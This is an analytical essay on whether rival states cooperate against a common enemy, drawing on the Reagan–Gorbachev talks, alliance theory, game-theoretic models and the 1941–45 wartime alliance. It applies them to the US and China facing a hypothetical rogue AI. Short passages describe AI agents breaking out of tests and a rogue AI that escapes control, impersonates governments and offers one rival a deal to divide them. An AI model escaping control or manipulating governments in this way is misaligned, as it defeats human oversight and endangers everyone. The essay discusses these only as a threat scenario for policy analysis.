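# Rival powers cooperating against a common enemy despite deep mistrust

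## The question and the terms it needs

States that distrust and arm against one another have sometimes worked together because they feared something else more. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany as allies from 1941 to 1945. A generation later, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit the nuclear weapons they had built against each other, and in the same years both took part in the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether the United States and China, each of which treats the other as its chief rival, would act together against an AI system that escaped everyone's control.

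### Reagan's question

The best-known version of the general question comes from US President Ronald Reagan. In November 1985 he met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva at the first summit between their countries in more than six years. On the first afternoon they walked from the conference villa to a pool house and talked in front of a fireplace, with only their interpreters present. Gorbachev told the story at an event in New York in 2009. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to fight UFOs*, he said Reagan suddenly asked what he would do if someone from outer space attacked the United States: "Would you help us?" Gorbachev said he answered "No doubt about it", and Reagan replied "We too."

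Gorbachev was recalling this more than twenty-three years later and through a translator, as the transcript on NewsBusters, a partisan American media site, shows. George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, was on the stage with him and said he had not been present at the original conversation. The American notes of the fireside talk, in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2025), cover missiles and Reagan's plan for a defence against them, but not the question about outer space. Gorbachev could still be right, because the interpreter wrote only a couple of sentences about the walk to the pool house, on Reagan's old films, and could easily have left out a light remark.

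The notes do record something similar. At dinner that evening Reagan answered Gorbachev's toast by repeating what he had just told Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, that if people found out "some alien life form" was approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, the knowledge would "unite all the peoples of the world". Fifteen days later Reagan spoke at a school in Maryland. In the Reagan Foundation's *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), he says he had told Gorbachev in private how easy "his task and mine" might be if another species threatened the world. Reagan's own account, given while the memory was fresh, therefore confirms that the idea came up in their private talks. But he describes it as an observation and mentions no request for help or promise of it, so Gorbachev is the only source for the exchange of pledges.

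Reagan went on using the idea in public. In his address to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987, he said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" before an alien threat (Hammons, 2015). He then asked whether an alien force was not "already among us", by which he meant war. According to the television producer Greenewald, in *Ronald Reagan’s Own Handwriting Emphasizes Importance of Alien Threat Reference*, the draft shows that Reagan kept the passage in by hand when his speechwriters wanted it out. This is one person's interpretation, but it fits with Reagan having repeated the thought for two years by then. He returned to the idea in Chicago on 4 May 1988, when asked to name the most important need in international relations. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens* interpreted his answer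 as being about what it might take to eliminate nuclear weapons. Earlier in the same session, he had said that he gave Gorbachev the benefit of the doubt "up to a point", and had quoted his favourite Russian proverb, "Trust but verify" (Reagan Library, 1988).

Reagan was less hopeful about the effect of a common enemy when he discussed a real one. In the session just before the fireside talk, he complained to Gorbachev of "inexplicable Soviet suspicion" during the Second World War, even though the two countries were allies against Hitler. His example was that Moscow would not let American bombers land on Soviet territory. That claim is too sweeping, because American bombers did use bases in Soviet Ukraine for some months in 1944.

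An invasion from space is an easy case for cooperation. Washington would not suspect Moscow of sending the invaders. Neither power built them or would lose anything it valued by destroying them, and in this scenario they cannot offer one side a deal. Each of these assumptions could fail with an AI system.

A rival is a state that another state distrusts and prepares to coerce or fight, even if the two trade heavily and their leaders meet often. An ally of convenience is an adversary with whom a state cooperates only because a third party is a greater threat, so the reason to cooperate disappears when the third party does. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and of every government, and that they cannot readily stop. This definition excludes a system that one government uses against another, which is a weapon however much harm it does, and a misbehaving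 system that engineers can switch off, which is an accident. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 do not meet the definition because their developers could still stop them.

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. This is already hard when the suspects are governments and criminals, because an attacker can plant false traces in the machines it breaks into. A rogue AI adds a suspect that nobody is directing. A government that blamed its rival for an AI's attack might retaliate against the state best able to help it fight the AI.

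### Enemies and dangers

A common enemy is an opponent that threatens both rivals and can choose, adapt and make offers. A common danger is a harm that both fear but that is not an actor. The aliens Reagan imagined would be an enemy, but he went on to compare them to war, which is a danger. Rivals have to solve quite different problems in the two cases.

Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 and invaded it in June 1941. Having made one such bargain, Germany could propose another, so the wartime allies had to worry about a separate peace, a deal that one ally makes with the enemy without the others. When the enemy can bargain, each partner wants assurance that the others will keep fighting.

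The United States and the Soviet Union shared a danger, nuclear war, that neither could escape by making a separate peace. Reagan told Gorbachev in their first private meeting that their two countries were the only ones that could start a third world war and the only ones that could bring peace. Gorbachev (1987), in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*, told a forum in Moscow that a "nuclear whirlwind" would sweep away "socialists and capitalists" together. The danger came from weapons that each side had built against the other and believed it needed, so reducing it meant giving up some protection against a rival that might cheat. The rivals therefore needed verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

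Neither rival could bargain with smallpox, and neither had created it or depended on it for protection. Vaccinating people in an Indian village did not change how secure the two powers were against each other. That left the work itself, and the questions of who would pay for it and who would get the credit.

A rogue AI might resemble all of these. Like Germany, it might choose its targets and adapt to resistance. If it could write and plan, it could also offer one government help against the other, or impersonate one of them. Like nuclear weapons, it would probably come from a programme that one of the rivals, or a company on its soil, had pursued partly to gain an advantage. That rival could lose the advantage by shutting the AI down, and might have to admit how it arose in order to warn the other side.

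Gorbachev raised a version of this worry at Geneva when he attacked the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. He said that defences in space would need so much automation that computers would make the important decisions while political leaders sat in bunkers, and that this "could unleash an uncontrollable process". In the Moscow speech he added that the growth and complexity of nuclear arsenals made the "obedience" of the weapons less likely. The argument served his interest in stopping the American programme, but the danger he described would start in one rival's own defences and threaten both.

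A rogue AI would resemble smallpox in how it might spread. It could copy itself across borders, onto machines in countries that had no part in making it, and one surviving copy might be enough to start the spread again. Which resemblance matters most would depend on the system. A crude program that only copied itself would be more like smallpox, while one that could negotiate would be more like Germany. Rivals would find it harder to unite against an AI that could negotiate, because it could work to keep them apart.

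### Five levels of cooperation

The question "Would you help us?" can be a request for very little or a great deal. Cooperation between rivals has at least five levels, and a government might accept one and refuse the next.

1. Not exploiting the rival's distress. On 11 September 2001, with American forces on alert after the attacks on New York and Washington, Russia called off a military exercise so as not to add to the alarm.
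2. Warning the rival. At the end of his first private meeting with Reagan, Gorbachev passed on an unpublished finding by Soviet scientists, who expected a major earthquake in the area of California and Nevada within three years. They put the chance of a magnitude of 7 to 7.5 at two-thirds, and he offered to have them give American scientists all the details.
3. Acting in parallel, where each side does its own part without a common plan. In the autumn of 1991 Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty to bind either of them.
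4. Acting on a joint plan. At Tehran in 1943 Stalin promised Roosevelt and Churchill a Soviet offensive to coincide with their landing in France.
5. Sharing secrets or control. By the fireside in Geneva, Reagan offered to share the results of his missile defence research with the Soviet Union, under an agreement that both leaders would sign.

The levels are ordered by how much each exposes a state to its rival. Leaving a rival alone while it is in trouble reveals nothing, while sharing the design of a missile shield reveals a great deal. Governments can skip levels. Allies can agree on an offensive and still keep secrets from each other, and a government can warn a rival of a threat and later profit from the damage.

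Gorbachev's reply to the American offer of shared research shows that rivals may agree more readily to hypothetical cooperation than to concrete cooperation. Within minutes of the offer, he pointed out that Washington did not believe the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and asked why Moscow should then believe that the Americans would share their results and take no advantage of them. If his later memory is right, he also promised without hesitation in the same conversation to help against an attack from space, which was easy to promise because the invader was imaginary.

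### Three answers, and the evidence there could be

Reagan's answer is that a grave enough threat unites rivals. In his view, once the threat is plain, governments will drop their quarrels over ideology or territory and work together, because those quarrels seem minor compared with survival.

A more pessimistic answer is that rivals hedge against and exploit each other even while they face a common enemy. Each government is thinking about the balance of power after the emergency, so it withholds secrets, leaves the other with the heavier burden, and listens if the enemy makes an offer.

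The remaining view is that rivals unite only where they have agreed beforehand how to warn each other, how to check on each other and who will command. Fear gives them a motive to unite but doesn't create these arrangements. A hotline that both sides answer, a way to inspect each other's computers and a decision about who gives orders may take years to set up, while an AI crisis might last days.

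The two leaders at Geneva disagreed about whether trust has to come first, which bears on this last view. Reagan opened their first private meeting by proposing that they deal with their suspicions before anything else. He said that nations arm because they mistrust each other, and that talking about arms while the suspicion lasts is "an empty exercise". Gorbachev told the Moscow forum that it was "wrong in principle" to put trust first and cooperation second, because trust grows out of "common endeavours". Reagan's remark about the aliens is closer to Gorbachev's position than to his own, since in it the shared task comes first and the suspicion dissolves afterwards. If Gorbachev was right, two governments that distrust each other can usefully begin with small practical arrangements before their relations improve.

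No government has faced a rogue AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Historical cases are the richest evidence because archives record what leaders feared, offered and refused, often day by day. A single good case can prove that rivals are able to reach a given level of cooperation. But there are few cases, and most are famous because the rivals cooperated. Historians have had less reason to write about threats that rivals failed to unite against. Statistics on many wars and treaties can partly correct for this, but they average over threats that have little in common.

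Experiments can identify causes in a way that archives and statistics cannot, because a researcher who gives one group a shared threat and withholds it from another knows what caused the difference between them. But the participants are ordinary people facing small stakes, so applying the results to governments requires a further argument. War games are closer to the event because the players face the AI crisis itself, but the crisis is scripted. If the organisers announce that the AI is rogue, they remove the attribution problem before play begins. Alliance theories and formal models show which assumptions lead to cooperation and which lead to betrayal. An observer can use them to decide what to look for, but they cannot establish that Washington or Beijing fits the assumptions.

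Only the present conduct of the United States and China is evidence about these two governments. It shows how they behave while the danger still seems distant, so it could mislead in either direction. A real emergency might make them more willing to cooperate, or it might convince each that the other was behind it. In that record, an inspection or a working communication line between the capitals should count for more than a declaration, because it takes effort to set up and the other side can see whether it works.

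## What theories of alliance predict when rivals share an enemy

### Balance of threat

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states ally to stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. No government stands above states to protect them, so the weak have reason to combine against the strong. The Cold War fits this view poorly because most other rich countries sided with the United States, even though it was richer than the Soviet Union throughout.

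Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, explained this by replacing power with threat. According to his theory, the balance of threat, states align against whoever seems most dangerous, and four things make a state seem dangerous:

- its total power, meaning its population, wealth, industry and armed forces
- its nearness, since most states can attack a neighbour more easily than a distant country
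- its offensive means, such as tank armies that can seize what others hold
- its intentions, as other governments perceive them

The Soviet Union had less total power than the United States, but it was closer to Western Europe, kept a large army nearby and looked more likely to use it.

Walt tested the theory on the alliances of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. States joined together against a threatening power more often than they sided with it, and ideology and foreign aid mattered relatively little. For example, in May 1967, with war against Israel looming, King Hussein of Jordan flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Egypt's president Nasser, whose radio stations had been vilifying him.

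Whether two rivals ally depends on whether each thinks the third party is more dangerous than the other rival. Walt gives no formula for this comparison, and two governments might disagree about whether a strong neighbour with unclear aims is a greater threat than a distant power with hostile ones. Without a formula, the argument can also become circular, because an observer who sees two states ally can always conclude that they must have felt threatened. To test the theory, historians need evidence of what leaders feared before they allied. A rogue AI would be hard to assess using Walt's list. It would have no territory, so nearness would mean little, and the two governments might not know its aims or how much computing power it controlled.

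### Why states fail to balance

Balancing against a threat is burdensome, so a state that expects others to do it may prefer to wait. Political scientists call this buck-passing. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) asked why the European powers rushed to each other's aid in 1914 but held back in the 1930s, although Germany threatened to dominate the continent both times.

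One explanation for why allies committed themselves tightly before 1914 but held back in the 1930s is that leaders' beliefs about attack and defence had changed. Before 1914 most leaders expected offensives to succeed quickly, so an ally left alone might collapse before help arrived. France therefore tied itself to Russia almost unconditionally. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also", although the Russians themselves wanted to avoid escalation. By the 1930s politicians and generals had lived through trench warfare and expected any defender to hold out for years. They thought they could safely let others fight first, and that even a victorious Germany would be exhausted by the war. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this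 was Britain's occasion to take the lead. In March 1939 Stalin said that the Soviet Union would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire.

Leaders were wrong on both occasions. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, and by the late 1930s attackers were much better placed than leaders assumed. In this account, a government's belief about how fast the enemy can win predicts its behaviour, whether or not the belief is true.

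When two superpowers face a common enemy, each can pass the buck, hoping that the other will confront it. Waltz argued that buck-passing cannot happen in a world of two superpowers, because no smaller state could stand up to either of them, and Christensen and Snyder accept this. But his argument assumes that each superpower is the other's enemy, and a common enemy adds a third player. If Washington believed that a rogue AI was spreading slowly and mostly through Chinese data centres, it might well wait for Beijing to deal with it.

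A state can also side with the threatening power. Walt treated this mainly as surrender by weak states with no better choice. Randall Schweller, in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994), objected that many states side with the stronger party because they want a share of what it takes. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten and no one was threatening Italy. The Soviet Union's pact with Germany in 1939 brought it eastern Poland and, soon afterwards, the Baltic states. Schweller concluded that satisfied states tend to balance, while states that want more look for a winner to join. His argument matters most when the enemy can make offers. The obvious strategy for such an enemy is to approach whichever rival is less content with its place in the world.

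### Ideological enemies

Britain and France failed to ally with the Soviet Union against Hitler between 1933 and 1939, even though all three had reason to fear him. Haas examined such cases in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021) and his book *Frenemies* (2022), and argued that two conditions decide whether a shared military threat will overcome hostility between regimes.

One factor in whether ideological enemies ally is regime vulnerability, or how susceptible a country is to a change of ruling ideology. A government that fears revolution worries that allying with a foreign ideological enemy would strengthen that enemy's sympathisers among its own citizens, so that it could lose power even if it won the war. A government secure at home has less reason to worry about this.

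The other condition is how far apart the states are in ideology. Two hostile regimes ally more readily when the ideology they fear most is that of the country threatening them, and less readily when one of them finds that ideology more tolerable than its would-be partner's. Many British and French conservatives of the 1930s were in the latter position, since they feared communism at least as much as Nazism.

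Christensen and Snyder reject ideology as the cause of the failure in the 1930s, pointing out that republican France and autocratic Russia formed a tight alliance before 1914. Haas's idea of vulnerability could explain the difference, since the tsar had no party in the French parliament, whereas French Communists loyal to Moscow won 72 seats there in 1936. But ideology doesn't explain well why Stalin made his pact with the regime most opposed to his own. Buck-passing fits Soviet conduct better, and fear of subversion probably explains more of the reluctance in Paris and London.

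*Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* applies Haas's framework to a more recent example, that of Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel in the 2010s. All four had reason to worry about Iran and had taken steps to check it, but they did not form a common alignment. Even the three with Sunni Muslim majorities did not combine against Shia Iran, and Turkey and Egypt leaned towards it at times. Balance of threat theory would predict more cooperation than this.

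### Allies of convenience

In 1833 the Ottoman Empire allied with Russia, which it had fought at least ten times, because it needed help against an Egyptian advance. Niou and Zeigler note in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* that the two empires fought three more wars over the next 81 years. The pact is a clear example of an alliance of convenience because it did not settle the partners' disputes.

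Evan Resnick found that the United States bargained weakly with regimes it disliked but needed against a common enemy, a pattern he examines most fully in *Allies of Convenience* (2019). An American president who allies with an unpopular dictatorship has to win over Congress and the public, so he describes the ally as better than it is. He then finds it hard to punish the ally's bad behaviour, because that would show the critics were right. In Resnick's cases, otherwise tough presidents gave way over Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, Iraq's support for terrorists and China's missile sales. Washington pressed Britain much harder during the Korean War, since few Americans objected to having Britain as an ally.

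His cases all pair the United States with much weaker partners in the second half of the twentieth century. China today is far stronger than any of those partners were. But the mechanism requires only a sceptical public and a leader who has defended an unpopular agreement, and any agreement with China would probably meet those conditions in the United States.

Patricia Weitsman, in *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), argued that states also form alliances to restrain their partners, which she calls tethering. In the League of the Three Emperors of 1873, Germany brought together Austria-Hungary and Russia, which were competing in the Balkans, so that each could keep watch on the other. In her theory, the type of alliance changes with the level of threat. States that feel mildly threatened keep their options open with loose agreements. When two states moderately threaten each other, they tether.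 A serious outside threat leads states to balance against it, and an overwhelming one may lead them to give in. She also argued that an alliance holds together only as long as its members fear the outside enemy more than each other.

Tethering can give two rivals a reason to sign an agreement even if they don't feel much threatened by anyone else. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to exchange information about dangerous AI could serve mainly to let each observe the other's programme. It would then be weak evidence of how they would act against a rogue AI.

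### Relative gains

Even partners who both profit from working together may refuse if one profits more. Joseph Grieco made this argument in 1988 against scholars who thought that states care only about their own, or absolute, gains. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal brings one state 20 and its rival 30. If k is 1, the first state values the deal at 10 and accepts. If k is 3, it values the deal at −10 and refuses, although it would have been 20 better off. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between adversaries.

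Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry is strongest when only two states matter and weakens quickly as more join in. In a world of many states, a government that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind the others that keep making deals. This objection is strong for trade among dozens of countries but weaker for a contest that two countries dominate.

In the same year, Robert Powell asked why a state should care about relative gains at all. In his model, states value only what they themselves end up with, but they can attack each other, so a rival's larger gain is dangerous if the rival can use it to win a war. Where war would be so destructive that neither side would start one, both can accept unequal gains. Powell's version seems the most useful for this subject because it replaces Grieco's unobservable k with a question about weapons. Nuclear arsenals make war between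 great powers ruinous, which should help them tolerate unequal gains, unless one side could come out of an emergency able to disable the other's arsenal.

Defeating a common enemy lets both rivals survive, which gives neither an advantage over the other. The dispute is over everything else that victory brings, such as territory, captured technology and the condition of each side's forces when the fighting stops.

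### The assurance problem

A small example shows how trust interacts with the losses from committing forces. Two powers face an enemy that will destroy both unless they beat it, and each values its own survival at 100. The probability of beating the enemy is 10% if neither power commits its forces, 30% if one does and 90% if both do. Committing lowers a power's payoff by c, whatever the outcome. Let p be one power's estimate of the probability that the other will commit.

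If this power commits, it can expect 90p + 30(1 − p) − c, which equals 30 + 60p − c. If it stays out, it can expect 30p + 10(1 − p), which equals 10 + 20p. It therefore does better by committing when

20 + 40p ≥ c

If the burden of committing is 30, the power commits when it sees at least a 25% chance that the other will. If the burden is 50, it needs at least a 75% chance. Above 60, it won't commit even if it is certain that the other will.

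| Cost of committing | Trust needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | None | Both commit, whatever each expects of the other |
| Between 20 and 60 | (c − 20)/40 | Both commit or neither does, depending on trust |
| Between 60 and 80 | No amount is enough | Neither commits, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 80 | No amount is enough | Neither commits, and joint action would not be worth its cost |

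At costs between 20 and 60, the powers face an assurance problem, in which each would cooperate only if it were sure that the other would. Game theorists often illustrate this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to catch a hare. Between 60 and 80, the powers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 70, joint action leaves each with 20, compared with 10 if neither acts, but a power that stays out while its partner fights gets 30. Reassurance would not help here, and the two would need a way to punish a power that stays out.

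The five levels of cooperation also differ in how much rivals must give up, so rivals may be able to cooperate at the lowest level without any trust, but even complete trust may not be enough for the highest.

Mistrust affects both sides of the inequality. It lowers p, because a power that distrusts its partner doubts that the partner will fight. It also raises c, because a power that commits uses up forces and reveals what it can do, and its partner may take advantage of this after the victory. With a rogue AI, even checking the partner's work could raise c. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that monitoring AI would expose military and economic secrets.

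Suppose two powers begin with p at 0.8 and c at 30. They commit easily, since 52 is more than 30. If fear of the partner raises c to 50 but p stays at 0.8, they still commit, though barely. If p falls to 0.5 but c stays at 30, they also commit, because 40 is more than 30. If both changes happen together, neither commits, because 40 is less than 50. Each power can also guess that the other's costs have risen, which gives it a further reason to lower p.

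In the same example, the enemy can gain by spreading distrust. At a cost of 30, a power that is sure of its partner expects 60 from fighting, but only 15 if p is 0.25. If the enemy offers to spare this power for staying out, and the power sees a 20% chance that the enemy will keep its word, the offer is worth 20. The power would therefore refuse the offer if it were sure of its partner, but accept it if p were 0.25.

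All this assumes that the two powers' efforts strengthen each other. Suppose instead that one power alone could beat the enemy 85% of the time, with the other figures unchanged. A power then commits when 75 − 70p ≥ c. At a cost of 30, it fights only if it puts the chance of the other fighting below about 64%. Trust now has the opposite effect, because the more a power relies on its partner, the more likely it is to stay at home. This is the buck-passing that Christensen and Snyder found in the politics of the 1930s. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, a survey by Konrad, includes complementarity between allies' efforts among the factors that shape how they fight. The value of trust therefore depends on whether one government could contain a rogue AI by itself.

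### Signals that separate partners

If cooperation depends on trust, rivals need some way to build it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd modelled two types of state. Trustworthy states prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, while untrustworthy states prefer to exploit. States can't see each other's type, and both types will claim to be trustworthy. Gorbachev's promise at Geneva to help against invaders from space was a claim of this kind, which any Soviet leader could have made without giving anything up.

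Kydd's solution is a costly signal, a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it but small enough that a trustworthy one would. In the example above, suppose one power is known to be reliable, with a cost of 50, but doubts the other too much to commit. Both then expect 10. If the doubted power is trustworthy and also has a cost of 50, being believed would lead to joint action and bring it 40, a gain of 30. If it is untrustworthy, with a cost of 70, being believed would let it leave its partner to fight alone and end up with 30, a gain of 20. Only a trustworthy power would benefit from making a concession of 25, so the partner can believe a power that makes it.

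Such a signal does not always exist, and trustworthy governments find it harder to prove themselves as betrayal becomes more tempting. If betraying the partner also brought spoils worth 10, the untrustworthy power would gain 30 from being believed, the same as the trustworthy one, so no concession could distinguish them.

Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do this. Kydd also argued that because trustworthy states can usually find a way to reassure each other, lasting conflict is a sign that at least one side is untrustworthy. That inference seems too quick, because leaders may misread a concession as weakness or a trick, and a weak government may be unable to risk one.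 Signals also take time. A government can withdraw troops over two years, but it may have no comparable way to prove its good faith in the first days of an AI crisis.

### Fighting over the spoils

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) sets out a simple economic model of allies who expect to turn on each other after they win. Two allies compete with a single opponent for a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort spent.

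If the allies will split the prize peacefully, victory is worth 225 to each of them and 450 to the opponent. Each ally also benefits from what the other spends, so each leaves part of the spending to its partner. Together they spend 50 while the opponent spends 100, and they win one time in three.

If the winning allies will fight each other for the whole prize, each will spend 112.5 in that second contest, which leaves victory worth only 112.5 to each of them. Together they spend 18 against the opponent's 72, so their chance of winning drops to one in five. The opponent's expected profit rises from 200 to 288, although it has done nothing to divide them.

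By the same rules, three players who each fight alone can expect 50 apiece. An ally who will share peacefully also expects 50, and one who will have to fight its partner expects 13.5. On these assumptions rivals have no reason to form an alliance, yet they do. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that intermediate limits on what each player can spend can make an alliance worthwhile. Real powers do face spending limits, so the puzzle is less severe for them. Still, allies who expect to fight each other do seem to put less into the joint fight, as Ke and colleagues also found in the laboratory.

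Niou and Zeigler reach the opposite result. In their model, each of three players divides its resources between arms and production, and the winners take what the losers have not spent on arms. Two of the players form an alliance that has some chance of breaking up into fighting. With three equal players, their equations give the allies a 44% chance of beating the third if a break-up is impossible, 56% if it is as likely as not, and 67% if it is certain. Because the allies may end up fighting each other, each fears being caught unprepared and does not leave the arming to the other. Both are better off than in a secure alliance as long as the chance of a break-up is below one half. When the allies are unequal, the weaker one spends a larger share of its resources on arms. In one example, the allies hold 46% and 29% of all resources, and if a break-up is as likely as not, the stronger spends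 35% of its resources on arms and the weaker about 45%.

The two models' predictions differ because their assumptions differ about what an ally has left after the victory. In the model of Ke and colleagues, effort used against the enemy is gone, and the contest between the allies starts anew. In Niou and Zeigler's, the arms that an ally builds against the enemy also protect it from its partner and increase its share of the spoils. Conquest fits Niou and Zeigler's assumption, because an army that takes a city can stay there. A government that shut down its own data centres to deprive a rogue AI of computing power would be closer to Ke and colleagues' model, because it would end up weaker against its rival. If it instead built AI systems to hunt the rogue one, it might end up stronger. Both governments might then build such systems eagerly, with less control over the result than either would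 like.

Niou and Zeigler assume that if the alliance collapses, neither ally can then join the third player, a simplification they admit they made to keep the calculations manageable. Their allies can fight each other but cannot make a separate peace with the enemy, so the finding that rivalry strengthens an alliance may not hold against an enemy that can bargain.

### Where the theories agree and conflict

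All of these theories predict that rivals with a common enemy will cooperate more at the levels that expose them least. They also predict that the rivals will keep something in reserve against each other and start to drift apart before the enemy is fully beaten, because by then the threat is shrinking and they will soon have to divide the spoils. Niou and Zeigler's example is the Arab states of the Gulf, which paid for Saddam Hussein's war against Iran in the 1980s. Because they also feared him, they formed an alliance among themselves and moved closer to the United States while supporting him. In 1990 he invaded Kuwait, one of the states that had helped him.

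Walt expects a greater threat to bring rivals closer together, but Weitsman expects states to give in once the threat is overwhelming. The worked example partly supports Weitsman, because joint effort is worthwhile only while it offers a good chance of victory. Reagan's idea that an invasion from space would unite the world assumes that people would still expect to win.

The two theories also give different reasons why a state stands aside. A buck-passer does so because it is confident that others can stop the enemy, while a state facing the assurance problem does so because it doubts that its partner will fight. Reassurance about a partner's resolve would therefore make a buck-passer less willing to act and a doubtful state more willing. Telling the two apart requires knowing what leaders expected of each other at the time, which the archives often record for the alliance against Hitler.

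## The alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, 1941–1945

### The Moscow talks of 1939

Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried and failed to negotiate an alliance against Germany in the spring and summer of 1939. Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed it on 17 April, a month after German troops had entered Prague. He wanted the three powers to promise to fight together and to make a military agreement on what each would contribute. Britain answered three weeks later by asking Moscow to declare that it would support Britain and France if they went to war over Poland, but offered no equivalent promise. By late July the three had agreed on much of the political text but had not started negotiating the military agreement.

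British, French and Soviet officers met in Moscow on 12 August 1939. The British delegation had come by slow merchant ship, and its head, Admiral Drax, had no written authority to negotiate. The Soviet Union did not border Germany, so the Red Army could reach the Germans only through Poland or Romania. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, asked whether those countries would let it in. The British and French replied that they surely would once Germany attacked, and suggested that he ask them. Voroshilov said that Britain and France should persuade the two countries, since they were their allies. The Polish government refused to let the Red Army in. Poland had fought Soviet Russia in 1919–21, and its government doubted that the Red Army would leave.

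Voroshilov waited until 21 August, got no clear answer and suspended the talks. Two days later Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed the non-aggression pact in Moscow, with a secret protocol that divided Eastern Europe between Germany and the Soviet Union. Poland's fear of Soviet occupation proved reasonable, because Soviet troops occupied the east of the country within a month.

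Historians disagree about whether Stalin ever wanted an alliance with the West. Robert Tucker, in *Stalin in Power* (1990), argued that Stalin had been working towards a deal with Hitler for years. Geoffrey Roberts, in "The Alliance that Failed" (1996), held that Moscow preferred Britain and France until talks with them stalled. The timing supports Roberts's view, since Vyacheslav Molotov, who replaced Litvinov in May 1939, turned down a German approach at the end of June and did not authorise his envoy in Berlin to show interest until 29 July.

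According to Churchill's memoirs, Stalin explained to him in August 1942 why he had made the 1939 pact with Hitler. Stalin had asked how many divisions each country would field against Germany, and learned that France would send about a hundred and Britain two, with two more later. The Soviet Union would need more than three hundred. He concluded that Britain and France meant to leave the fighting to him. They suspected that he wanted to drag them into a war from which he would profit. Each side needed assurance from the other, while Hitler could offer Stalin territory and peace at once.

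### Invasion and German aims

For twenty-two months before June 1941, the Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil while Britain fought Germany. Churchill warned Stalin in April 1941 that German forces were moving east. Stalin suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into war with Hitler, and his armies were unprepared when Germany invaded on 22 June.

Churchill, who had tried to crush the Bolsheviks after the First World War, broadcast that evening that Britain would help Russia. Many British and American officials expected the Red Army to collapse within weeks or months. Lytton (2012), in a thesis on early British aid, found that British leaders soon changed their minds and came to see the Eastern Front as the most important one. But *History of Anglo-Soviet Relations 1943–1950* (1958), a work sympathetic to Moscow, quotes the union leader Jack Tanner, who told the Trades Union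 Congress in September 1941 that a minister hoped the German and Russian armies would exterminate each other. Tanner meant John Moore-Brabazon, the minister of aircraft production, who stayed in office until the following February. In Washington, Senator Harry Truman had proposed in June that America help whichever side was losing, so that the two sides would kill as many of each other as possible. Neither government adopted either idea as policy, but Stalin could read about both remarks in the newspapers.

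The United States joined the alliance more slowly. Roosevelt was sending supplies to Moscow by the autumn of 1941, but the United States entered the war only in December, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Hitler declared war. Britain was already at war with Germany when it gained an ally, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had therefore chosen to join it while peace with Germany was still an option.

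Hitler's aims did more than any agreement to hold the alliance together. He intended to destroy the Soviet state and settle Germans on its land, and his planners expected tens of millions of people there to starve. In the autumn of 1941 he ordered his commanders to refuse any offer of surrender from Leningrad. Russia had left an earlier alliance in March 1918, when Lenin gave up huge territories to Germany in exchange for peace, and Stalin may have considered doing the same. Pavel Sudoplatov, a Soviet intelligence officer, told investigators in 1953 that soon after the invasion his chief, Lavrenty Beria, had him ask the Bulgarian ambassador whether Germany would stop the war in exchange for Ukraine and other lands. Sudoplatov later described the approach as a deception to gain time. Whether or not it was sincere, Hitler made no offer that Stalin could have accepted and survived.

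### Lend-Lease

The United States supplied its allies under Lend-Lease, a law of March 1941 that let the president provide goods without immediate payment. *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (Harrison, 1993) puts American deliveries to the Soviet Union at $10.67 billion and British aid at £312 million, a total of nearly $12 billion. North America sent about 17.5 million long tons of cargo. Almost half crossed the Pacific to Siberia in Soviet-flagged vessels, which Japan let through because it was at peace with Moscow, and the Arctic and Persian routes carried about a quarter each. German attacks made the Arctic route notorious, but overall losses were small. Anastas Mikoyan, who handled the trade as a Soviet minister and had no reason to overstate American help, estimated in *Report from Mikoyan to Stalin and Molotov Regarding Lend-Lease Shipments*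 that by 1 May 1944 about 5% of the American cargo had sunk and 87% had arrived.

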